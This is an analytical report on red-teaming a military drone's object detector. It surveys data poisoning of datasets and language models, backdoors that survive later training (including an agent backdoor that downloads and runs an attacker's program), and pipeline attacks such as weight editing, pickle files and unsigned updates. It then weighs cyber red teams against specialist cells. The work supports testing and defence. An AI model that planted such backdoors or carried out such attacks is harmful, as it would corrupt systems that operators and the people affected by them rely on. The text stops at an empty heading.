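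The researchers tested the effect on a model privately. Someone who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions in the dataset, so the researchers looked for purchasable pictures whose captions already suited their purpose. They replaced 1,000 of these, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The work required machine learning skills to choose the captions and replacement pictures, but not to buy the domains.

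This particular attack is harder now because six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a picture, and the most popular download tool can check them. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper still had none. Hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that avoids the problem by archiving the pictures themselves.

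Very little of this applies directly to the drone. Its photographs come from government cameras, and nobody can buy the domain that hosts them. Web data matters if the developers start with a general vision model that somebody else trained on web pictures and then adapt it to aerial photographs, a step called fine-tuning. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes outsourced training and fine-tuning of downloaded models as common practice for object detectors. A red team should therefore ask where the starting model came from. An attacker who can tamper with that model at its source has a much more direct route than buying domains and hoping the effect survives fine-tuning.

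*AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned detectors in military use, argues that attacks that add invisible noise to stored images are unrealistic because armed forces strictly guard their data and imaging equipment. It focuses on visible patches instead. A cyber red team can test whether this security is strict, so a test plan should not assume that it is.

An enemy who knows where the drones collect their training photographs could introduce visible patches without any intrusion, by parking trucks with orange panels there. But the people who label the pictures would draw correct boxes around those trucks, and the detector would learn to find them. The enemy would need a "clean-label" attack, in which the labels stay correct and the picture alone misleads the model. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on detectors, but designing one takes considerably more machine learning skill than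 deleting a box.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Attackers used to assume that they had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because they train on more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, larger models trained on more text, with the largest receiving more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

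The researchers measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a model's output is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Results were similar when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

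Models learn to produce gibberish easily, and the figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a language-model agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. The attack also needed enough clean examples to stay hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

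In its account of the 2025 experiments, Anthropic thought that the low number would help attackers less than it seems. It reasoned that their main difficulty was already getting their data into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Getting text in is not always hard. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles, if nothing else stopped them.

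No comparable experiment has shown that a constant number of poisoned images can corrupt an object detector, and a military dataset is small enough for spot checks to be useful. If the drone's developers have 8,000 photographs, 250 poisoned ones are about 3% of the total, and a reviewer who opens 100 at random has roughly a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The same check on billions of web documents would almost certainly find nothing, so the result is alarming mainly for models trained on more text than anyone can read. An attacker targeting a detector may have to make each poisoned photograph look harmless to a person.

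The closest evidence from images comes from tests on models that answer questions about pictures. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that the image triggers that worked poorly with 1% poisoned data all worked consistently at about 5%. However, performance on clean inputs varied noticeably between triggers, so an attacker who only raised the share of poisoned data might damage the model enough for someone to notice.

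### Surviving later training and the physical world

A developer may retrain a poisoned model on clean data before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on such data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether any would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models of three sizes from scratch, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts. It never issued the command on a standard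 test without the trigger. After the initial training, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one.

The design of the poison made a great difference. The figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. An intruder with perfect access to the training data could easily have picked the weaker version. Other backdoors do not survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean training on human preferences deactivated one that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning.

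All of these are language models. Developers of detectors also retrain their models, often several times before a system reaches the field, and DoD's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems warns that configurations normally change rapidly. Each new version gives the attacker another chance to get in but may erase what they planted earlier. To claim a lasting effect, a red team has to retrain the model as the developers would and measure the effect again.

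The trigger must also work in front of a camera. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with the trigger always in the top left corner. When they moved it to 144 positions across the frame, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. Changing the trigger's size also made the attack less successful. To address this, they photographed a real mug from several angles and inserted it into the poisoned pictures at many sizes and positions. For the drone, a tester would similarly need pictures of orange panels from different heights and directions, because 300 copies of one panel pasted into the same corner would probably achieve nothing.

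Published work gives only limited help to a penetration tester trying to plant a backdoor in an object detector. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes backdoor research on object detection as still in its early stages and identifies a T-shirt as the first physical trigger. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) presents a physically realizable backdoor for aerial images, but against a model that classifies whole images. Liu and colleagues argue that stable backdoors are harder to plant in a detector because it must locate objects as well as classify them.

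### Along the drone's pipeline

Poisoning data is only one way to corrupt the drone's detector. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER at DARPA, said security work had focused too much on the model. He listed the operating environment, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as other places to attack. Most have weaknesses a penetration tester would recognize.

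An attacker can corrupt data as early as the sensor feed. If the drone sends video to the ground without authentication, an attacker with a suitable transmitter can replace it with false footage. A detector on the ground station would then process the false footage, while one on board would still process the real footage, although the operator might not see it. If the developers save the received video for training, the next version of the model can also be trained on false frames. Injecting these frames requires specialist radio skills that network testers and machine learning researchers normally lack.

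The photographs then go into a data store. A stolen password, or a folder that everyone on the project can write to, is enough to add or replace pictures. The tester still has to work out what the model will learn from them. If every truck with an orange panel was photographed at noon on the same gravel road, the detector may learn to ignore trucks on gravel at noon, and the panel would have no effect elsewhere. The developers may also delete near-identical pictures when they remove duplicates.

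Labeling often involves outside contractors, which brings shared accounts, reused passwords and staff the program office has never met. An intruder with a labeler's account can delete the boxes around trucks with panels. Training treats everything outside a box as background, so each deletion teaches the detector to ignore such trucks. This is about the easiest poisoning attack for a cyber team to understand, but it is also easy to catch if two people label every picture and someone compares their work.

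The training code usually depends on dozens of software packages, many of them from public repositories. With a malicious package or a stolen developer's key, an attacker can add a few lines of code that, as the pictures load, paste an orange panel onto some trucks and remove their bounding boxes. The stored photographs stay clean, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal the change. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) lists the data, the training procedure and the model's weights as places to introduce a backdoor. The attacker needs to read the rest of the code carefully, because developers commonly shift colors at random during training to make a detector more robust. If the panel turns green or gray half the time, the model may never learn to associate orange with the missing boxes.

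Training produces a model file, which an intruder can steal, replace or alter. Stealing it is familiar work for a penetration team. A detector with 100 million four-byte parameters takes up 400 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the owner encrypts the file, the thief can look for the key or copy the parameters from memory while the program runs. The model and the code that prepares the pictures together give an attacker white-box access. The thief needs the code because a model that expects pixel values from 0 to 1 gives nonsense when it receives values from 0 to 255.

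Files in Python's "pickle" format, long a common way to store models, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. An attacker who plants such a file gains control of the computer without changing the model's parameters. Penetration testers have exploited this kind of flaw in other software for decades. However, the model's output stays the same unless they take further steps to change it.

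Altering the parameters takes skill as well as access. For example, a tester could try to hide the truck that has a confidence of 0.91 (log-odds of 2.31). The tester could find the constant added to every truck score and lower it by 4, which would reduce the truck's confidence to 0.16, too low for an alert. But the confidence for similar trucks without a panel would also fall that low, and the next routine test would reveal the damage.

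The tester really wants to subtract 4 only when the panel is present. Let h(x) be the output of some unit inside the network that is close to 1 when the picture contains an orange panel and close to 0 otherwise. The altered score is

new log-odds = old log-odds − 4h(x).

The confidence stays at 0.91 when h(x) = 0 and falls to 0.16 when h(x) = 1. If the unit also responds weakly to ordinary trucks, with h(x) = 0.1 for example, the confidence for those trucks drops to 0.87, which a test might not detect. But a unit that also responds to brick roofs or rust would cause unexplained misses in many places.

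A trained network rarely has a unit that does this job neatly. The tester has to search for one, combine several, or retrain the stolen model on poisoned images and swap it in for the original. Each option requires someone who can examine a network's internal responses and check its accuracy on realistic data. For language models, the BadEdit method inserts a backdoor directly into the weights, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares it with backdoors planted through poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program, also treats weight manipulation as a separate way to place a trigger. A cyber team could use a packaged tool of this sort, but someone would still have to adapt it to the drone's detector and confirm that it worked.

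The finished model file travels to the drones through an update channel. If the drones accept unsigned updates, an attacker who controls a maintenance laptop or a distribution server can install any model on all of them. The attacker could also install an old, genuine version with known blind spots, which takes no skill in training models. A digital signature prevents substitution along the way but doesn't protect against a model that somebody poisoned before the developers signed it.

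The onboard computer is the last stage of the pipeline. With physical access to a drone, an attacker may find an open maintenance port or a boot process that runs unapproved software. The simplest sabotage is then to raise the alert threshold in a settings file from 0.5 to 0.95. The model is unchanged, but the truck scored at 0.91 no longer triggers an alert. A tester needs to know only what the threshold does. However, the change affects every truck, so an operator who can see vehicles on the screen but gets no alerts may soon suspect a fault.

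### Who has which skills

The table covers all four families of attack and describes typical training.

| Attack | Skills cyber red teams have | Skills they usually lack | Skills neither they nor model researchers usually have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Finding out which camera and software the target uses; automating queries | Computing or estimating gradients; training substitute models; telling a robust model from a failed attack | Printing and painting patterns; optics and thermal materials; flight trials |
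| Model extraction | Reaching the model's interface; getting around query limits; stealing the file | Choosing informative queries; training a copy and measuring how closely it agrees with the original | Running queries through the electronics of a captured drone; cryptanalysis for near-exact copies |
| Poisoning | Stealing credentials; compromising suppliers; changing stored files unnoticed | Designing triggers; choosing pictures and labels; checking that the effect survives cleaning and retraining | Building physical triggers; placing them where the drone's owner collects imagery |
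| Pipeline attack | Exploiting unsafe file formats, build servers and unsigned updates; replacing files | Altering weights without a visible loss of accuracy; anticipating how changes to training code affect the model | Injecting false video into radio links; modifying onboard hardware |

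## The case for retraining existing cyber red teams

Cyber red teams already know how to plan an attack on a military system, carry it out under agreed rules and report the findings to people who can act on them. Supporters of retraining think it is cheaper to teach these teams about machine learning models than to build a second organization of people who understand models but have never attacked a fielded system.

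*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for retraining existing cyber red teams. Six of its seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, three of them at its Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the Department of Defense. The paper describes AI red-teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, meaning that attacks on learned models should become a specialty within cyber red-teaming, as attacks on cloud services did.

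They want cyber red teams "augmented with additional AI expertise", and don't claim that today's teams can do this work unaided. They expect the change to take considerable research and investment. They also want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, and expect the two communities to merge gradually. They don't specify how a cyber team should acquire the expertise, so sending existing members on a course or hiring a machine learning engineer would both fit the proposal. Much of their case therefore also supports a mixed team.

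The position is fairly new even to those who hold it. In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues still treated the relationship between AI red-teaming and conventional red-teaming as an open question in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and three of them later wrote the 2025 paper.

### A model surrounded by ordinary software

Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. In the reconnaissance drone, the detector is a single file, while the camera driver, video link, ground station and update channel are conventional engineering. Sinha and colleagues expect weaknesses in a complex system to come from how the model and the software depend on each other, not from the model alone.

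They add that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. An enemy who wants to hide a convoy from a drone could spend months designing a paint pattern to fool its detector, or could use a stolen maintenance password to raise its alert threshold. A team that tests only the detector or only the network will miss one of these attacks, so it does not properly imitate an enemy.

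Testing the parts separately can also miss flaws that appear only in combination. Suppose the drone's video link is well encrypted and its detector works reliably on sharp pictures. When an enemy jams the radio, the link saves capacity by sending blurred pictures, and the detector misses most trucks in them. Separate teams testing the link and the detector would pass both. Conversely, a system can be secure even though one of its parts is weak. If an operator checks every frame before the force acts on it, a detector that is easy to fool may do little harm.

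These are good reasons to plan one attack on the whole system, but weaker reasons to prefer one kind of staff, because different people can carry out different parts of the same plan. How often the model is the weakest link may also change. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), cyber red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access to military networks. If that continues, fooling the model may more often be the easier route.

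### Procedures and tools

Sinha and colleagues think cyber red teams have already solved several problems that AI red teams are only starting to face, including how to choose what to attack. Cyber teams write a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have and which techniques they normally use. For the drone, the team might imitate an enemy who owns a captured drone of the same type but has no access to the developers' network. Such an attacker couldn't poison the training data, so the team would prioritize painted patterns. AI red teams often skip this step. Critics have complained, for example, that researchers work hard to make chatbots reveal dangerous information without checking whether a web search would find it.

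Rules of engagement are another strength. They set the scope of the test, protect the testers legally and settle who reports flaws to whom. The system's owner must define the outcomes it wants and let the testers publish after a grace period, while the testers must stay within bounds and follow the agreed threat model. A researcher who attacks a company's model without such an agreement, even in good faith, may be breaking the company's terms of use.

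The security profession also has a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, and they agree on when to publish so that the maker has time to respond. Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination between AI companies. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness.

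A military red team might find a backdoor in a vision model that a drone's developers downloaded. Other programs may be using the same model, so the team would have to warn them without revealing classified details about the drone. Cyber red teams have probably handled a similar problem when they found flaws in commercial products that many military networks use.

Finally, cyber teams have better tools. Kali Linux and Metasploit are collections of attack programs that testers can use together. AI red-teaming tools are mostly research code that nobody regularly maintains, and they tend not to cover the software around the model. Companies are developing commercial tools, but Sinha and colleagues could not tell how widely used they are.

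Sinha and colleagues conclude that it will be "easier, faster, and cheaper" to extend the existing arrangements than to start again. That is plausible for disclosure routines and rules of engagement, which took decades to develop. But other teams can adopt these procedures without handing the work to cyber red teams, and Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt them. The Software Engineering Institute also has some stake in the answer, since its staff wrote one of the standard guides to coordinated disclosure.

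### The precedent of the cloud

Supporters of retraining can cite Sinha and colleagues, who note that cyber red-teaming adapted to the internet, then to cloud services and then to connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. Each time, the field gave some structure to the new technology and learned new techniques from it. Work on self-driving vehicles followed a similar course, with researchers building simulators to test whether a cyberattack on a vehicle's communications could cause a collision.

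The precedent is encouraging, but military test teams have been slow to adjust. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the annual report for fiscal year 2025, still lists cloud systems among the subjects on which cyber test teams need more expertise, although armed forces had been moving data to the cloud for years. If the same teams take as long to learn about models, the department will field many machine learning systems before it has enough people to attack them.

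Moving to AI models may also be a larger step for testers than moving to the cloud was. A cloud server is still a computer with accounts, permissions and programs, so testers can use much of what they already know. Sinha and colleagues name three properties that distinguish AI. It works in domains such as vision, where ordinary software performs poorly. It fails in ways people don't predict, sometimes because of particular training examples whose effect appears much later. It is also opaque, so a tester who sees a failure may not be able to explain it.

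They think a cyber team can cope with these differences if it changes how it works. It should repeat tests under varied conditions, since a single success or failure may be chance, and search deliberately for rare failures. They have a reasonable point about opacity, since penetration testers are used to learning about a program from its responses. However, testers can usually also take the program apart and find instructions that a person wrote, which a detector's parameters do not contain.

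Others conclude from these differences that AI differs in kind from software and needs its own institutions. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest route through both. This explains why one plan should cover both types of weakness, but it does not show that the same person can exploit both. Calculating a painted pattern is just as hard for a tester even if an attacker would rather steal a password.

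### What the published papers show

The main data behind the position come from an earlier review by six of the same seven authors and one colleague. They examined 69 papers on cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned. Sinha and colleagues report that all of the AI papers but none of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. The cyber papers covered the other stages better, and none of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software.

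The cyber result looks strong at first. Suppose the papers were a random sample of real engagements and a share s of all engagements included an attack on a model. The chance of finding none in 69 would be

(1 − s)⁶⁹,

which falls to 5% when s is about 0.042. On that assumption, one could be fairly confident that fewer than about 4 in 100 cyber engagements touched a model.

But published papers are not a random sample, because military red teams publish little and DOT&E gives classified results from its assessments to the owners of the networks, not to journals. A team could have attacked dozens of military models without appearing in any literature review. Many cyber engagements also took place on systems that had no learned model to attack.

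Every AI red-teaming paper in the review involved attacking a model, partly because that is normally why researchers call work AI red-teaming. Researchers also leave out steps their experiments don't need, such as scanning a network to reach a model they already have on a laptop. The review's title refers to generative AI, so the review is weaker evidence about people who attack image detectors.

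Official records suggest that military cyber teams have started this work but do little of it. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2023 the department's cyber red teams were among the partners developing ways to assess AI and machine learning. Its 2025 report listed 72 exercises, assessments and campaigns under the Cyber Assessment Program, which tests whether military commands can carry out their missions under cyberattack. Only one assessed AI and machine learning. This count covers only one program, and red teams may have attacked models in acquisition tests outside it. Still, it is closer to military practice than a count of papers, and it supports the same general conclusion.

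The two groups seldom do each other's work, but that could be as much a reason to put them in one team as to retrain cyber red teams.

### The argument from software testing

Two officials at CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from a different starting point. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as a safety and security evaluation by a third party. They treat it as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of software testing. Testers have spent more than four decades improving methods for software, and Spring and Bawa see no reason to create a separate process for AI.

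They answer three common claims about why AI is special. One is that AI can endanger people, but ordinary software can too. In 1986, a race condition in the software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish. Such faults are hard to reproduce, and it can be hard to tell which lines of code to change, so testers were dealing with erratic failures long before they tested neural networks.

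Another claim is that AI needs special tests for reliability in unfamiliar conditions. Spring and Bawa reply that the designers of automatic brakes already have to consider slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The last claim is that AI behaves unpredictably and may change its answer after a tiny change in the input. They counter with a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, where changing one or a few bytes of network traffic could give an attacker control of the machine.

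In the NGINX example, as in evasion, a small change has a large effect. The fixes differ, though, because a detector may have no faulty line of code to correct.

Spring and Bawa also appeal to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding a nontrivial question about the behavior of every possible program. But engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs, so the theorem is poor evidence that ordinary software is as hard to predict as a trained network.

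These problems don't defeat their broader argument, which is mainly about organization. They accept that AI testing differs from cyber testing in its tools and technical details, and claim only that the strategy and operations are much the same. That is a good reason to put the drone through one test program with one schedule and one set of reports. It doesn't settle who should compute the gradients, because that is one of the technical details they set aside.

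CISA was already acting on this view. Spring and Bawa wrote that the agency's red-teaming services covered AI systems and that partners had begun requesting penetration tests of large language models. They did not report how well those tests went. Their support is also not entirely independent of the Carnegie Mellon argument, because Spring had earlier co-written a report on ranking vulnerabilities for the university's Software Engineering Institute.

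### Permission to attack live networks

Existing cyber red teams are also allowed to attack the Department of Defense's own networks while people are using them, a practical advantage that a university laboratory would struggle to match. The department's *DoDI 8585.01*, an instruction issued in January 2024, defines the teams' scope and authorities and assigns responsibility for judging the risks of their work. It also covers deconfliction, which means making sure that one test does not interfere with another or with real operations. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) reported that the instruction was meant to close gaps in earlier guidance.

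The instruction also provides for checking the teams' skills and qualifications. If the department wanted its cyber teams to attack models, it could add that skill to the existing checks. A new organization would need both a skill standard and permission to operate.

Cyber red team members also already need security clearances, because they work on sensitive and classified networks. A machine learning researcher from outside government may have to wait months for a clearance, and some would not qualify. Even designing a painted truck may require classified information, such as the drone's altitude or camera type.

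The teams can also use the access they already have. In fiscal year 2025, the Cyber Assessment Program ran six long campaigns in which red teams stayed in networks and used access gained in one command to prepare for attacks in other regions. Such lasting access would suit an attack on training data. A team with access to the drone developers' file server could wait for the developers to add new photographs, alter some, and see whether anybody noticed before the next version of the detector reached the field. DOT&E also counted nine missions in which teams tested physical security, looking for ways that entering a building could get them into a network. The same skills might get a tester to a maintenance laptop that loads models onto drones.

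Teams with authority to operate on live networks still face obstacles. DOT&E has had to work with mission owners to get red teams timely approval for activity on networks, particularly sensitive ones. Military commands also remain cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, and usually allow only controlled, low-impact effects. The owner of a real detector would probably refuse to let anyone poison its live training data. The team might instead use its live-network authority to prove that it could reach the photographs, then train a separate model on poisoned copies, which would not need that authority.

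Some tests need no such authority. A team that drives painted trucks under a test drone needs permission from the range and the drone's owner, but has no reason to enter an operational network. Existing teams therefore have the greatest advantage in pipeline attacks, poisoning and theft of the model file, and the smallest in physical evasion.

### Flaws that no patch removes

The comparison with the cloud is also weak because many flaws in models have no simple fix. If a tester finds that anyone on the internet can open a private storage folder, its owner can change the permissions the same day. Sinha and colleagues accept that flaws in models are harder to repair, and note that over a decade of research on adversarial examples has made little progress toward robust image classifiers. Training on altered images can reduce errors, but a different attack may still succeed.

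Advocates of retraining reply that cybersecurity has unpatchable flaws too, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its memory cache. An attacker can measure those traces to learn secrets such as passwords. Software changes block some versions of the attack, but eliminating the whole class would mean giving up much of the speed that guessing provides.

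The other example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. The basic protocol can't verify this information, so one network can falsely announce another's addresses and receive traffic meant for that network. Engineers can't replace the protocol because too many networks depend on it. In both cases, engineers block the specific attacks they know about, add safeguards that make attacks harder, and avoid relying on any single defense.

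Sinha and colleagues want red teams' reports on model flaws to distinguish a class of vulnerability from a particular case of it, as public catalogs of software flaws already do. For the drone, the class might be "painted patterns can hide vehicles from the detector", and a particular case could be an orange panel that hides one type of truck from directly overhead. Retraining the detector might stop that panel from working, but the report should still list the class as unresolved and recommend other protections.

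Suppose the owner adds a second detector that uses a thermal camera. The panel hides the truck from the first detector on 80 of 100 passes, and the thermal detector misses the truck on 20 of 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail on 16 of 100 passes (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). However, an enemy could look for a covering that changes both the truck's color and its heat. The misses would then coincide more often, on up to 20 of 100 passes even if the thermal detector became no worse. A red team therefore has to attack both detectors at once instead of just multiplying their miss rates.

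The reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks cyber practice assumes every flaw has a patch, but its examples are exceptions. Sinha and colleagues themselves observe that developers often fix cyber vulnerabilities with small code changes, while many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Cyber red teams that rarely dealt with flaws that have no known fix would encounter them in most tests of a model.

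Spectre and the routing protocol also show how engineers manage a flaw once they understand it. With models, it can be hard to tell whether a defense has worked. After the developers retrain the detector, the old panel may no longer fool it, either because the detector is more robust or because it has learned to recognize that one panel. To find out which, the red team must design a new pattern against the retrained model. This takes the same knowledge of optimization as the original attack, so teaching cyber teams to write better reports about unpatchable flaws would not be enough.

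According to Sinha and colleagues, AI users are not yet locked into insecure designs, as users of internet routing are. A cyber red team that joined the drone program early could argue for a system that remains safe when the detector is wrong, for instance by requiring a second sensor to confirm its detections. That advice depends more on experience with whole systems than on knowledge of gradients, and is among the more useful things an existing team could offer immediately.

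### Teams that are already busy

The most immediate objection is that these teams have too little time for the work they already do. DOT&E blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" for limits on testing against red teams that imitate hostile states in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, its account of fiscal year 2022. In its newest annual report, dated March 2026, DOT&E called for more trained cyber red teams to meet increasing demand and said cyber teams must be fully staffed.

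Retraining would make the shortage worse at first. If a team of 20 sends four people on a six-month course, it loses 24 of its 240 person-months that year, or a tenth of its capacity. If those four then spend half their time attacking models, the team will still have a tenth less capacity for network tests until it hires replacements. The training might also help graduates of the course leave for better-paid jobs in industry.

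Supporters can reasonably answer that other proposals would also add to the cyber teams' workload. A separate group of model specialists would still need someone to get them into the training server or the update channel, and that would often be the same overworked red team. Retrained members could at least carry out both the intrusion and the attack on the model without waiting for another unit to become available.

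The department would still have to choose which skills to teach. DOT&E wants cyber test teams to learn more about unusual network protocols, radio links and the cloud. It also wants them to have expertise in using AI to attack and defend networks. A team could learn all of this and still not know how to attack a machine learning model, for example by hiding a truck from a detector.

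## The case for specialist cells

Supporters of specialist cells believe that a learned system fails differently from ordinary software, so its testers need different skills and a career that keeps their knowledge current. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on image classifiers, not on the staffing of military tests.

### What a failed attack proves

If a tester hides a truck from a drone's detector, the missing alert proves that the detector can be fooled, whatever the tester's skill. But if the detector still finds the truck, it may be robust or the attack may have been clumsy, and the test report would look the same either way.

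Even machine learning researchers have often mistaken weak defenses for strong ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. The inventors claimed that all nine resisted attackers with white-box access. Seven appeared strong only because they hid the gradient that attack software follows. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the inventors' limits on pixel changes.

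One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six 1s followed by four 0s. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixel. But a brightness of 0.71 adds a seventh 1, so small changes can still alter the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real encoding, then calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it works well enough over many small steps. The inventors' own attack had left the classifier 50% accurate, while this one reduced its accuracy to zero with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

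Another method hid the gradient by randomly resizing each picture and adding a random border. Its inventors thought an attack covering many of the random choices would be "computationally impossible", and their best attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices, much as an attacker does when designing a painted pattern, and again reduced the accuracy to zero.

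When an attack fails, an experienced attacker looks for signs that the attack itself is at fault. An attack should succeed more often as the attacker changes the pixels more, and should always succeed when there is no limit on the changes. A white-box attacker, who can see the model's parameters, should also do at least as well as one who can't. The original results for thermometer encoding broke this last rule. A classifier that combined the encoding with training on altered images was 80% accurate against a white-box attack but only 67% accurate against images built on a different model. A stronger white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered its accuracy to 30%, which was worse than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

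By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defense were testing it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences and got around all of them. The teams behind twelve of the defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every defense of the period was weak.

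More important for staffing, Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, worked out which part of the defense mattered, and chose a better quantity to maximize. Their attacks were simpler than those the defenses' inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

Researchers who publish at the best conferences misjudged their own defenses, so a network tester with a few months of training would probably make the same mistakes. But these studies are also a reason not to fill a cell with any machine learning graduates who apply. The defenses' inventors knew how to train models but were worse at breaking them. They also had little reason to keep looking once their attacks had failed, which is a reason to use testers who get no credit when a defense survives.

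### Whether robustness is still hard to judge

These results are old, but recent work gives little sign that the problem has been solved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Position* that even resistance to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the earlier studies, so this opinion is not fully independent. *Position* is mainly about language models, which it describes as harder to test because "harmful" text has no formal definition and gradients are less useful for choosing words. By that reasoning, the drone's detector is one of the easier systems to test.

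Packaged tools can also mislead testers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved on the same model. One well-known attack scored 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% from another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts. A tester who used the weaker version could easily report that a fragile model was robust.

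New defenses can also defeat the standard tools in new ways. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defenses that add "dummy" categories to a classifier. Standard attacks push a picture into a dummy category, which counts as a success but does the defender no harm. Adapting an attack to each new defense often takes much manual effort and insight. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) reported the same mistake in a neighboring field, where fixed attacks had made models look better at protecting their training data than they were.

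A military program also has to pay for these checks, because it can't rely on volunteers to correct its mistakes. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), outside researchers have broken more than 50 published defenses, but will probably do this less often for language models because they are so expensive to run. Outside researchers also can't check a classified detector without being given access.

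Some evidence weighs against the need for rare experts. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break image defenses, says that evaluating such defenses is challenging even for expert researchers, but that people in the field generally consider them much easier to break than traditional security systems. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", yet in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents devised stronger attacks on language models without a person in the loop, although they did much worse without a library of earlier methods. A cell may therefore need fewer people than it would have in 2020, but it would still need someone who can tell whether an unsuccessful attack is evidence that the model is robust.

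### Rates instead of break-ins

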